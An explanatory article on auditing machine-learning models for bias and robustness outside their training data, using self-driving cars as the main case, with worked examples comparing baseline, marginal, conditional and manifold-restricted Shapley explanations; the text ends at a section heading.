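# Testing AI models outside their training data for bias and robustness, with autonomous vehicles as the main case

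## What it means to test a model outside its training data

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples, called training data. Developers usually evaluate the model on a test set, which consists of examples held back from the same collection. Testing outside the training data means running the model on inputs that the collection represents poorly or not at all, and checking whether its behaviour meets a stated requirement. Self-driving cars especially need these tests because they keep encountering scenes that no developer has collected, and a mistake can injure someone.

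*Why you should care about on-manifold explanations* (2020), a post by the London AI company Faculty, illustrates what "outside" means with two features, a driver's age and years of driving experience. Most people learn to drive at about the same age, so when many drivers are plotted by these features, nearly all the points fall close to a sloping line. A 20-year-old with two years' experience is on the line, while a 20-year-old with 30 years' experience, who cannot exist, is far from it. The line is the data manifold, the region of possible inputs where the training data lies.

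*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) gives the general form. If d hidden factors generate n measured features, then apart from noise the data obeys n − d constraints, and a data point can move in only d directions without becoming unrealistic. In the drivers' case, n is 2, d is 1, and the constraint is roughly "experience equals age minus 18". Nobody can write down the constraints for a camera image with millions of pixels, so in practice people use "manifold" loosely to mean the region of inputs like those in the training data, and call any input outside it off-manifold.

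### Rare, adversarial and impossible inputs

A flock of birds across the road is a rare input, meaning that it can occur in the world but the training data contains few or no examples of it. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, measured how rare such scenes are at Waymo, the robotaxi company. An automated filter kept 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles of driving logs, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then discarded most of those, leaving roughly 0.03% of the original distance. Waymo's fleet had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, and the same share of that distance would be some 60,000 miles of scenes such as bird flocks and falling scooters.

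An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make the model fail, such as a stop sign with a printed pattern computed to defeat a sign detector. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes alterations that people cannot see but that still cause false predictions.

Impossible inputs come only from testing procedures. Some explanation tools, for instance, black out random pixels of a camera frame and record how the output changes. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) points out that an image classifier might happen to label any picture full of random black pixels "dog", and an explanation of a real dog photograph would then partly reflect that quirk.

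Whether a failure matters depends on which of these inputs caused it. If a car mishandles a rare scene, the failure will eventually happen on a road, and the auditor needs to know how often and how badly. A failure on an altered stop sign requires an attacker with a motive and a pattern that still works at the angles and distances from which a moving car sees it. A failure on a frame of scattered black pixels hurts nobody directly. These categories can overlap. A dirty lens or failing sensor, for example, can black out part of a real frame, so someone who knows the vehicle has to judge which images its cameras could plausibly produce.

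### Robustness and the two senses of bias

Robustness is how far a model's performance holds up when inputs move away from the training data. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and surveyed 128 practitioners for *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. They insist that evidence about one kind of change does not establish robustness to another. For example, a detector that works in fog may fail in low sun. A proper robustness claim therefore names the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the condition and the pass mark, such as a minimum accuracy for a particular classifier under image noise of a given severity. An audit is a structured check of a model's behaviour against such a requirement, by its developer or by an outsider. It involves more than testing, because the auditor must also judge whether the tests are sufficient to support the claim.

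A model has unwanted bias when its errors or decisions depend on something that should not matter. In ordinary speech, this means a personal attribute, such as skin color. A pedestrian detector is biased in this sense if it misses people with dark skin more often than people with light skin.

Engineers also use "bias" to mean reliance on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for a bad reason. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) retells a well-known medical case in which a skin-cancer classifier relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. A similar problem occurs in driving, where researchers often score a planner by how closely its path matches the one a human driver took in a recording. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving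 Planners* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that removing the camera input from such planners leaves the reported scores almost unchanged, because the car's own motion dominates them. *Driving on Memory* (2026) recounts similar results, in which planners with no perception at all still scored competitively.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* that straight driving and regular turns make up about 90% of manoeuvres in nuScenes, a standard driving dataset. A program that simply continues whatever the car was doing will therefore match the human driver most of the time, but it will also keep going when a child steps into the road. Newer benchmarks try to prevent such programs from scoring well. NAVSIM, for example, discards scenes that can be solved by assuming the car keeps a constant speed.

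Both senses of bias apply when a group of people is rare in the training data. A person in a wheelchair is owed the same protection as any other pedestrian, and she is also an unusual input for a detector trained on few images of wheelchairs. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1% of the pedestrians in a test set. If the detector missed all of them, its overall miss rate, the share of pedestrians it fails to detect, would be at most one percentage point higher than if it had found them all.

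A shortage of data also makes the audit less reliable. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model for classifying skin conditions that differed only in their random starting values, then compared their accuracy by skin type. On one type, with 798 test images, accuracy varied between versions by more than sampling noise readily explains (p = 0.03, a result they call exploratory). For the darkest type they report, they had 109 images, too few to draw a reliable conclusion.

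### Why a good test score cannot settle the matter

In the driver example, an insurer could have two models that produce a risk score. Model A computes 100 minus twice the driver's years of experience, and Model B computes 136 minus twice the driver's age. The two formulas give the same score for everyone who learned to drive at 18, so a test set made up only of such people can't distinguish the models.

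| Driver | Model A (experience) | Model B (age) |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 40, 22 years' experience | 56 | 56 |
| Aged 50, 1 year's experience | 98 | 36 |
| Aged 20, 30 years' experience | 40 | 96 |

The bottom row matters little in practice because that driver cannot exist. The middle row describes a real person who learned to drive late, and Model B scores her as a safe, experienced driver.

This does not depend on the models being simple. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that for any classifier there is another that agrees with it on the entire data manifold but yields almost any explanation its maker wants. Training fixes a model's behaviour only along the manifold, so its behaviour in directions that lead away from the manifold depends on chance details of the training run.

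D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers with the same design and data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values. On the ordinary test, all 50 scored about 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The ordinary score was almost no help in predicting which classifiers would do better on the pixelated copies. These models are now old, but a larger one in the same study, pre-trained on far more data, had a similar problem despite scoring higher. Its scores had a spread of 1.9 points on low-contrast pictures, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test.

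A stress test, which D'Amour and colleagues define as an evaluation on inputs chosen to probe one requirement, can distinguish such models. An auditor can split the test set into groups and compare results, such as miss rates for adults and for children. She can shift the whole test set, for example by adding snow to every frame. Or she can build matched pairs of scenes that differ in one respect that should not matter, and check whether the output changes.

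### The parts of a driving system, and where an audit can enter

Most self-driving software began as a chain of separate modules. Detection finds and labels the road users in the sensor data, prediction estimates where each will go, and planning chooses a path for the car. According to Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, the main weakness of this design is that perception errors pass down to planning and grow on the way. End-to-end systems replace the modules with a single network that turns sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. Hu and colleagues write that the drawbacks of these systems include being hard to interpret and fragile in rare scenes.

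The newest designs add a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text. In some designs, this model also outputs the driving action itself. In others, it runs slowly in the background and guides a faster planner. These designs are moving from research into commercial use. *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the ride-hailing company Bolt has chosen Nvidia's Alpamayo software, whose models write out reasoning before they plan, for at least 25,000 cars in Europe.

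Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid system. One component fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data for quick reactions, while a vision-language model provides hints about unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, there is room to drive past, but the language model can signal that the car should turn round. A decoder combines both streams into predictions and a proposed path. A separate validation layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

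Companies disagree about whether all this is necessary. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as builders of end-to-end systems and quotes a Waymo vice president saying that pure end-to-end designs do not meet the company's safety bar. Axios adds that the standards Waymo recommends would also protect Waymo's head start.

A system's design determines which parts an auditor can test. If the system is modular, she can test the detector alone against labelled photographs, or give the planner a perfect description of the scene and see whether it still errs. She can change the inputs to a pure end-to-end network and observe the outputs, but there may be no intermediate list of detected pedestrians to check. Waymo's hybrid system produces such lists.

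The tester's access to the model also matters. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Black-box access lets the tester send inputs and record outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal activity, and outside-the-box access adds code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results. They also warn that failures can arise from interactions between components. A validation layer may catch a planner's bad path before the car follows it, and components that work well separately can fail together, so testing one model isn't enough to establish how the whole car will behave.

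### Explanation tools

Explanation tools promise to show why a model produced an output, which would help an auditor find a shortcut before it causes a crash.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its part in one output. Shapley values, a widely used kind, average what a feature adds over all sets of the other features, so they need a rule for what the model outputs when some features are missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every attribution method rests on some such assumption. It also cautions that a high score does not establish that changing the feature in the world would change the outcome. The choice of method can even change whether a feature appears to support or oppose a prediction. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applied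 four methods to one diabetes prediction by one network. One method counted the patient's body-mass index as evidence against diabetes, and two others counted it as evidence for diabetes.

A heatmap shows an attribution over the pixels of an image as colours on top of the image. Rawal and colleagues argue that people tend to rate a heatmap as good when it highlights the region they would look at themselves, whether or not the model used that region. For example, if a car brakes and the heatmap colours the pedestrian red, people can easily be persuaded that the model was responding to the pedestrian, even if it wasn't.

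A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would change the model's output. For example, it might show that a car would have braked if the cyclist had been half a metre closer. *XAudit* (2022), a mostly theoretical study, finds these explanations extremely helpful for auditing whether a model is sensitive to a given feature, because each one can save the auditor many queries. Its result for counterfactuals applies to linear classifiers, which are much simpler than the neural networks used for driving.

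Written reasons are the newest tool and the easiest to read. A language-based driving model can generate text saying that the lane ahead is closed and that the car will slow down and steer left. This text is useful to an auditor only if the car then slows down and steers left because the lane is closed. Wagner and colleagues found that stated and executed actions disagreed in 50 to 97% of rare scenarios, depending on the model. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports planning that relied on a shortcut in the text instead of correct written reasoning.

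### Does behaviour off the manifold matter at all?

Many researchers think auditors should avoid much of the space outside the data. Frye and colleagues argue that a model's outputs may be erratic where it wasn't trained, so an explanation that draws on them is "garbage-in-garbage-out". They work at Faculty, which develops the on-manifold alternative, where explanations use only inputs that resemble real data. Rawal and colleagues argue that an explanation of a model's behaviour on real data should not change when only its off-manifold behaviour changes.

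*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) examined three programs that generate test inputs automatically and found that they produced many invalid inputs. Running and reviewing these inputs costs money without clear benefit.

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) questioned whether altered road signs pose a practical threat to self-driving cars. In their experiments, an altered stop sign fooled the system only from a small range of distances, so a moving car would soon identify it correctly. They thought such attacks might prove "a curiosity with little practical impact" unless someone could build a pattern that worked from most viewpoints, and they left open whether that was possible.

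The objection holds for impossible inputs but not for rare ones, because rare inputs do occur. A count of failures on impossible inputs such as blacked-out frames does not estimate danger, and reporting it as an estimate wastes the time of the auditor's client. But auditors cannot always keep the two kinds of input apart. Many explanation tools routinely query the model on impossible inputs, so whoever controls the model's behaviour on those inputs can control the explanation. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* gives the example of a bank whose classifier relies mainly on features such as gender while its explanations mention only finances.

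Confining the explanation to the manifold blocks that trick, but it also hides how models differ off the manifold. Frye and colleagues consider it a merit of their method that two models which agree on the data receive the same explanation. Models A and B above would look identical to the auditor, even though one would give the 50-year-old who has just passed her driving test a score of 98 and the other would give her 36.

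## Mathematical analysis: explanations computed on and off the data manifold

An explanation tool runs the model on a set of inputs and can show only how the model behaves on those inputs. Shapley values are useful for studying this limitation because their formula separates the choice of inputs from the rest of the calculation, and small cases are easy to work out by hand.

### The Shapley formula

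The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its players. In machine learning, the features are the players and the model's output is the earnings. For a model with n features, the score of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are available, so the last bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S. The fraction weights this change by the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when a tool reveals the features one at a time in random order. The score is therefore the average change in output when the tool reveals i.

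*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) lists four conditions that the Shapley formula satisfies. The scores add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal scores, a player who adds nothing gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of games equal the same weighted sum of each game's scores. Shapley proved that no other formula meets all four, which is the usual argument for using it.

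But the proof applies only once v has been chosen, and researchers have to choose it because a network built for five inputs cannot run on three. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that researchers have chosen v in so many ways, with such different results, that the uniqueness proof no longer identifies a single explanation.

Most of the dispute concerns three value functions. Below, x is the input the tool is explaining and X is a randomly drawn training example.

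Baseline Shapley values take the missing features from one fixed reference input b, such as an all-black image:

v(S) = f(x on S, b elsewhere)

Marginal Shapley values take them from a random training example, whatever the available features are, and average over many draws:

v(S) = E[ f(x on S, X elsewhere) ]

Conditional Shapley values average only over the examples that match x on the available features:

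v(S) = E[ f(X), given that X equals x on S ]

The baseline and marginal rules combine features from two inputs, and the result can lie off the manifold. Suppose x is a 20-year-old with two years of driving experience, and the tool replaces her experience with that of a 50-year-old who has driven for 32 years. The model then scores a 20-year-old with 32 years of experience. The conditional rule would fill in about two years, which is typical for 20-year-olds. According to Sarpong and Commey, marginal and conditional values are guaranteed to agree only when the features are statistically independent, which the parts of a street scene never are.

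### A person and a crosswalk

Suppose a braking model has two inputs, whether a person is ahead and whether there is a crosswalk. Every training scene contains both, written (1,1), or neither, written (0,0), and the two kinds are equally common. Model f brakes, meaning it outputs 1, whenever there is a person. Model g brakes whenever there is a crosswalk, and model h brakes only when there are both. The three models agree on every training scene.

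An auditor now wants to know why each model braked in scene (1,1). With two features there are only two orders in which to reveal them, and the formula becomes

φ(person) = ½ ( v(person) − v(nothing) ) + ½ ( v(both) − v(crosswalk) )

and likewise for the crosswalk. For model f, the marginal calculation goes as follows. With nothing available, the tool averages f over the training scenes and gets 0.5. With only the person available, it fills in the crosswalk at random, but f outputs 1 either way, so v(person) is 1. With only the crosswalk available, it fills in the person from a random scene, where there is a person half the time, so v(crosswalk) is 0.5. With both available, the output is 1. The person's score is ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the crosswalk's is ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.

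Model g gives the reverse, (0, 0.5). For model h, either feature alone leaves the average at 0.5, so each feature gets ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

The conditional calculation gives different scores. When only the person or only the crosswalk is available, every matching training scene contains both, and all three models output 1 on those scenes. Whichever model the auditor has, v(nothing) is 0.5 and the other three values are 1, so both features score 0.25.

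Baseline values depend on the reference b. With the empty scene (0,0) as b, the scores are (1, 0) for f, (0, 1) for g and (0.5, 0.5) for h. With (1,1) as b, the reference is identical to the scene, so every score is zero.

Models f and g differ on the input (1,0), a person with no crosswalk, where f brakes and g does not. The training data contains no such scene, but people do cross in the middle of the block. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was doing so in Tempe, Arizona. Conditional values never evaluate the models on this input, so an auditor cannot use them to detect g's failure to brake.

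Marginal values do use it, but they can still hide whether a model brakes for a person in mid-block. A fourth model, k, brakes for a person, a crosswalk, or both. Its marginal values are 0.25 and 0.25, the same as those of h, yet k stops for the person in mid-block while h drives on. The tool ran both models on (1,0), but averaging the outputs hid this difference. An auditor who can run that query should read the output itself before looking at any attribution.

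### The case against off-manifold queries

Frye and colleagues went beyond the general warning that a model may behave erratically where it had no training by building a case with a known right answer. They generated 10,000 synthetic data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A detector learned to pick out the outliers with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation of an outlier should score those five features highest. Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds when there was more. Conditional values failed far less often.

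This experiment is good evidence that marginal scores can mislead, but weaker evidence that the model was at fault. When a tool splices an ordinary point full of 0s with an ordinary point full of 1s, the result mixes the two in a way no ordinary point does, so it was reasonable for the detector to flag it. Frye and colleagues themselves note that the splicing creates outliers. The scores were misleading because they combined the anomaly in the original point with new anomalies that the tool had created.

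Their other objection is that marginal values can miss the effect of a sensitive feature, such as sex or race, when a model reproduces that effect from the remaining features. Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then trained a second network that didn't use sex directly but made the same prediction as the first for 98.5% of people. The marginal value for sex fell to zero in the second network, while the conditional values were similar for both. Frye and colleagues conclude that the two networks have the same gender bias.

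### True to the model or true to the data

Sundararajan and Najmi worry about the opposite error, in which a feature the model never uses gets a large score. In one of their examples, a model squares y and ignores x. At a rare point where both equal 5, the output exceeds the average by about 22.5, and conditional values assign half of that excess to x because x and y identify the point equally well. They warn that such a score in a fairness audit could lead people to believe a model is sensitive to a feature it doesn't use.

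Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health records from 25,535 people. They fitted a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but did not use body-mass index. The marginal value for body-mass index was therefore zero, but the conditional value was not, because heavier people tend to have larger waists. They suggest that conditional values could expose a model that relies on stand-ins for a forbidden feature, though an ordinary check of correlations could do so too.

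The two camps disagree about what it means for a model to depend on a feature, but an auditor can often avoid choosing between them. Marginal values reflect that deleting the sex column would change the first census network's predictions but not the second's. Both networks treat men and women unequally, to nearly the same degree, and conditional values reflect this. Both facts matter because they show whether deleting the column would help and whether there is any disparity to correct. The auditor can establish them more directly by altering the column and comparing predictions for the two groups. With a pedestrian detector, she has little alternative to the group comparison, because the inputs are pixels and none is labelled with a person's skin color.

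Chen and colleagues argue that the right value function depends on the purpose, and they tested two purposes. In the first, loan applicants wanted to lower their predicted risk of default. The researchers reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. Predicted risk fell much further when the features were ranked by marginal values. This was almost inevitable because, for a linear model, a feature's marginal value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much resetting the feature changes the model's score.

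The second purpose was to find the genes that affect a drug response. The researchers randomly chose 40 of 1,000 genes measured in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. They then fitted a type of model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they gave some credit to genes the model had dropped. This is useful to a biologist who is using the model to study the disease.

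An audit resembles the loan case because it examines the model itself. Another result from Frye and colleagues supports this, although they present it as a strength of their method. They show that as a model approaches perfect accuracy, its conditional values come to depend on the data alone. They predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no facts about other drugs, then trained 1,024 models, one for each subset of those facts. The original model's conditional values closely matched the average accuracy that each fact added across those models. So conditional values can show which facts are informative, but an auditor looking for a fault in a particular model mostly gets a description of its dataset.

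Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, goes further than Chen and colleagues and calls the conditional approach fundamentally unsound from a causal point of view. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, question using Shapley values to measure feature importance altogether, arguing that it leads to mathematical problems.

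Conditional values also have to be estimated, which is a practical weakness. When features are continuous measurements, no other training example matches x exactly, even on one feature. The average then runs over x alone, so every feature gets the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this with a linear model of diabetes progression that was trained on records from 442 patients and used three of the ten available features. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features received identical conditional values.

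Frye and colleagues avoid the problem by training a second network to estimate the averages. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* proves that one version of this method reintroduces the fault, because a sufficiently flexible second network converges on the same exact-match averages.

Better estimates are now available for tables of data. Olsen and Christensen used TabPFN, a network that its developers pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables and that needs no retraining for each new average. It gave the most accurate conditional values in most of their tests, came close in the others, and took much less time. They kept to small tables because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. Eight features make 256 sets, and thirty make more than a billion. A camera frame has millions of pixels, so any tool that works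 on images can sample only a tiny fraction of the sets.

### Weighting queries by how common they are

A model's owner can make explanations that rely on off-manifold queries look innocent. Researchers have therefore looked for value functions that keep the splices, because they separate f from g, but limit the influence of unrealistic splices.

*Threading the Needle* proposes Joint Baseline Shapley. It splices x with a baseline b, as baseline values do, and multiplies the output by the density of the data at the spliced point. If y stands for the splice, then

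v(S) = f(y) × p(y)

where p(y) is high for common inputs and close to zero for impossible ones. The paper proves that this is the only value function that satisfies a particular list of axioms. The most important of these is robustness. Suppose two models differ only in proportion to how scarce the data is, so that at every input their difference times the density is at most ε. Then their value functions may differ by at most a fixed multiple of ε.

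Baseline values and conditional values both fail this condition. Conditional values fail because the average covers only inputs that share the available features. If those features are unusual, the average depends entirely on the model's behaviour in a region with little data.

The paper tests this with two networks that predict income from census data. The networks gave the same prediction for more than 99% of test cases but differed off the data manifold. Sex influenced both networks' predictions on real data. From the first network to the second, the baseline value for sex became negative and the conditional value fell by more than half, while the Joint Baseline value fell only slightly.

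The drawback of this stability is that the scores explain the product of output and density rather than the output alone. In a test on 50 photographs, the experimenters removed the highest-scoring pixels first and recorded how quickly the classifier's output fell. Ordinary baseline values did better, with an area under the curve of 0.504 against 0.549 for Joint Baseline Shapley (lower is better). Joint Baseline Shapley did better only on output times density, with 0.207 against 0.270.

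*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) gives an example in which a version of the method that averages over many baselines assigns a score of zero, for every input, to the only feature the model uses. The two features are independent, each with a standard normal distribution, and the model computes exp(x₁²/2). The method multiplies this output by the data density, whose factor exp(−x₁²/2) cancels it, so the product depends only on the second feature.

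The weighting has a worse consequence for driving, where it can hide a dangerous failure. In the crosswalk example, with the empty scene as baseline, the splices (1,0) and (0,1) have zero density, and every model gets (0.25, 0.25) again. Suppose the data did contain people mid-block, in one scene out of a thousand, with the remaining scenes split equally as before. The two scores for f would then differ by 0.001, and those for g would not differ at all. That 0.001 gap would be the only sign that g fails to stop for someone in the road, and an auditor could easily mistake it for rounding error. Density is a sensible weight for estimating how often something will happen, but an audit also has to consider how bad it will be.

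### Restricting queries to a region the auditor chooses

Taufiq and colleagues propose a different compromise, which they call ManifoldShap. The auditor picks a region Z of inputs. The tool makes the same splices as for marginal values, discards those outside Z, and averages the model's output over the rest. If Y stands for a random splice, made of x on S and X elsewhere, then

v(S) = E[ f(Y), given that Y lies in Z ]

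This version, the simplest, assumes that changing one model input leaves the others unchanged. The general definition lets the auditor specify how features affect one another. In either version, the model's behavior outside Z does not affect the scores. If two models differ by at most δ inside Z, their value functions also differ by at most δ.

The tool needs a classifier to determine whether an input belongs to Z. Taufiq and colleagues suggest several ways to define Z. It can contain every point where the density exceeds a threshold, or it can be the smallest region that holds a chosen share of the data. The scores become ordinary marginal values as Z expands to include every input, and become more robust but less faithful to the effect of changing a feature as Z shrinks.

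Taufiq and colleagues measured this trade-off on a synthetic problem with two features whose correlation was 0.85. The true output depended only on the first feature, so ranking the second one higher was a mistake. They explained 500 data points with each method. The ranking was wrong for none of the points with marginal values, 4% with ManifoldShap and more than 30% with conditional values.

They then switched to a model that behaved identically in a region holding 99.9% of the data but responded to the second feature outside it. Marginal values ranked the second feature as most important for more than half of the points, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%.

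Taufiq and colleagues count this second result against marginal values because they hold that a model is mainly characterised by its behaviour on the manifold. A driving auditor should be slower to agree, because the new model did respond to the second feature and marginal values reflected that. A manifold defined as a region with 99.9% of the data leaves out one case in a thousand. The rare scenes that Waymo's reviewers kept from its driving logs made up only about 0.03% of the distance, so such a manifold could exclude all of them.

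They also ran tests on the records of 6,172 criminal defendants and on crime statistics for US communities. The models decided real cases by race alone, ignoring two columns added to the data, but behaved differently off the manifold. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most cases and never ranked either added column first. Marginal and conditional values both ranked the added columns first more often than race.

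### Setting the region to rare but possible scenes

The definition allows Z to be any region that contains x and at least some of the splices, so it need not be the data manifold. An auditor could define Z by what is possible on a road rather than by what is common in the data. In the crosswalk example, she could define Z as the two training scenes plus (1,0), the person in mid-block.

With only the person available, the tool now fills in the crosswalk at random and keeps both results, so v(person) is 1 for f and 0.5 for g. With only the crosswalk available, it discards the splice (0,1), which is outside Z, so v(crosswalk) is 1 for every model. The table gives the resulting scores for person and crosswalk, in that order.

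| Model brakes for | Stops for a person in mid-block? | Marginal | Conditional | ManifoldShap with (1,0) added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f: a person | Yes | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| g: a crosswalk | No | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0.5) |
| h: both together | No | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0.5) |
| k: either one | Yes | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The last column shows the distinction needed for safety. Models f and k, which stop, share one pair of scores, and g and h, which don't stop, share a different pair.

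The column is also flawed because the crosswalk scores 0.25 even though model f does not respond to it. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature scores zero if each feature has its own permitted range in Z, every combination is allowed, and the unused feature's range covers all its values in the data. Under these conditions, the unused feature does not affect whether an input belongs to Z. Here the crosswalk does affect this, because a scene without a person is in Z only if it also has no crosswalk.

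She could fix this by adding the empty crosswalk, which is an ordinary scene. But Z would then contain all four combinations, the scores would revert to the marginal ones, and h and k would look the same again. So the scores depend heavily on Z, and a reader cannot interpret them without knowing Z. Sarpong and Commey similarly recommend that anyone who publishes any attributions also state the assumptions behind them.

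The region Z only filters splices, so if no driving scene in the training data contains a wheelchair, no splice will contain one either, however large the auditor makes Z. She would have to add such scenes from a test track, a simulator or an image generator.

The choice of features also matters. Pixels spliced from two photographs almost never make a possible photograph, so a sensible region would exclude nearly all such combinations. The method is more promising when the features are objects and conditions, such as a pedestrian, a crosswalk or low sun, and a simulator can render each combination. Somebody who knows the roads must then decide which combinations can occur. That person can also run the car's software on the rendered scenes and see whether it brakes, so attributions are useful mainly when there are too many combinations to inspect one by one.

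### Gradients

Many heatmaps come from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. A gradient is a direction in input space, so part of it may point along the data manifold and part away from it. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) measures alignment as the length of the part along the manifold divided by the total length. A score of 1 means that the gradient describes a realistic change to the image. A random direction scores about √(k/d) on average, where k is the dimension of the manifold and d is the number of pixels. For the paper's small images of handwritten digits, with k = 10 and d = 1,024, this is about 0.1.

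Bordt and colleagues found that gradients scored above the random level on all six of their image datasets, and that popular refinements of them scored higher. People who compared heatmaps for the study found the better-aligned ones more structured. High accuracy did not guarantee good alignment. Adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered inputs, improved alignment on every dataset.

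In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) prove that, for very small random noise, a model's gradients lie close to the manifold if and only if the model is much less sensitive to noise that points off the manifold than to noise in general. They also trained classifiers on small photographs with increasing pressure towards robustness. Sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell first, while accuracy remained high and the gradients came to resemble real image structure. With still more pressure, the classifiers also stopped responding to realistic changes, and accuracy dropped steeply.

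The insurance example from the previous section shows how little this tells us about rare inputs. Model A scored drivers by experience alone, and Model B by age alone. A third model could compute 118 minus age minus experience, which gives the same scores as the other two for everyone who learned to drive at 18. Its gradient lies exactly along the manifold, and moving perpendicular to the manifold, such as by adding one year of age and subtracting one year of experience, doesn't change its output. By both standards this is the ideal model. But it gives the 50-year-old with one year's experience a score of 67, the same as a 34½-year-old with 16½ years' experience.

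A model with this kind of off-manifold robustness treats an unusual input like the nearest usual one. This is right for sensor noise, which should not affect braking, but dangerous for a real scene whose nearest neighbour in the training data requires a different action. The theorem also applies only to tiny changes, and removing a crosswalk from a scene is a large one.

### What people do with the scores

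These distinctions matter in an audit only if the person reading the scores acts on them correctly. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus et al., 2026) compared eight kinds of Shapley value, including baseline, marginal and conditional ones. Its 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of cases such as financial transactions and loan applications. In each review, the participant saw a model's risk score, with or without an explanation, and decided whether the case was risky.

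No kind of Shapley value reliably improved the accuracy of these decisions, though several made people more confident in them. With conditional values, the odds that a participant reported a higher level of confidence were 1.58 times those without an explanation, while the odds of a correct decision were almost unchanged, at 0.99 times. Participants found some kinds much clearer than others. The clearest was a variant of marginal values that draws each missing feature separately, which breaks every link between features. The standard numerical measures of explanation quality did not predict which kinds people would find clear.

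The study used tabular data, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues caution that images may give different results. Its participants were also judging cases with a model's help, which is a different task from judging the model itself. Testing whether attributions help people find a bias requires experiments in which the researchers know the bias is present.

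## Controlled experiments: do explanation tools find a bias that is known to be there?

An auditor who sees a suspicious heatmap usually has no known answer to check it against, so researchers test explanation tools on models with a planted bias. They add a mark to the training images of one class, such as a hospital's tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty, and train a model on these images. The mark predicts the class perfectly, so the model tends to learn it. The researchers also train a control model on the clean images and run the explanation tool on both models. A good tool should single out the mark in the biased model and ignore it in the control.

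The model must learn the planted bias, because no tool can find a bias that the model doesn't have. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) checked this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by adding the mark to images that a model had put in other classes and counting how often it switched to the marked class. They called a model biased if it switched more than 85% of the time, while a control had to switch less than 10% of the time for every mark.

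This check is a useful audit even without an explanation tool, because anyone who already suspects the tag can paste it onto some X-rays and see whether the output changes. Revealing a tag that nobody suspects is a harder and more valuable use for such a tool.

### A marker on every car

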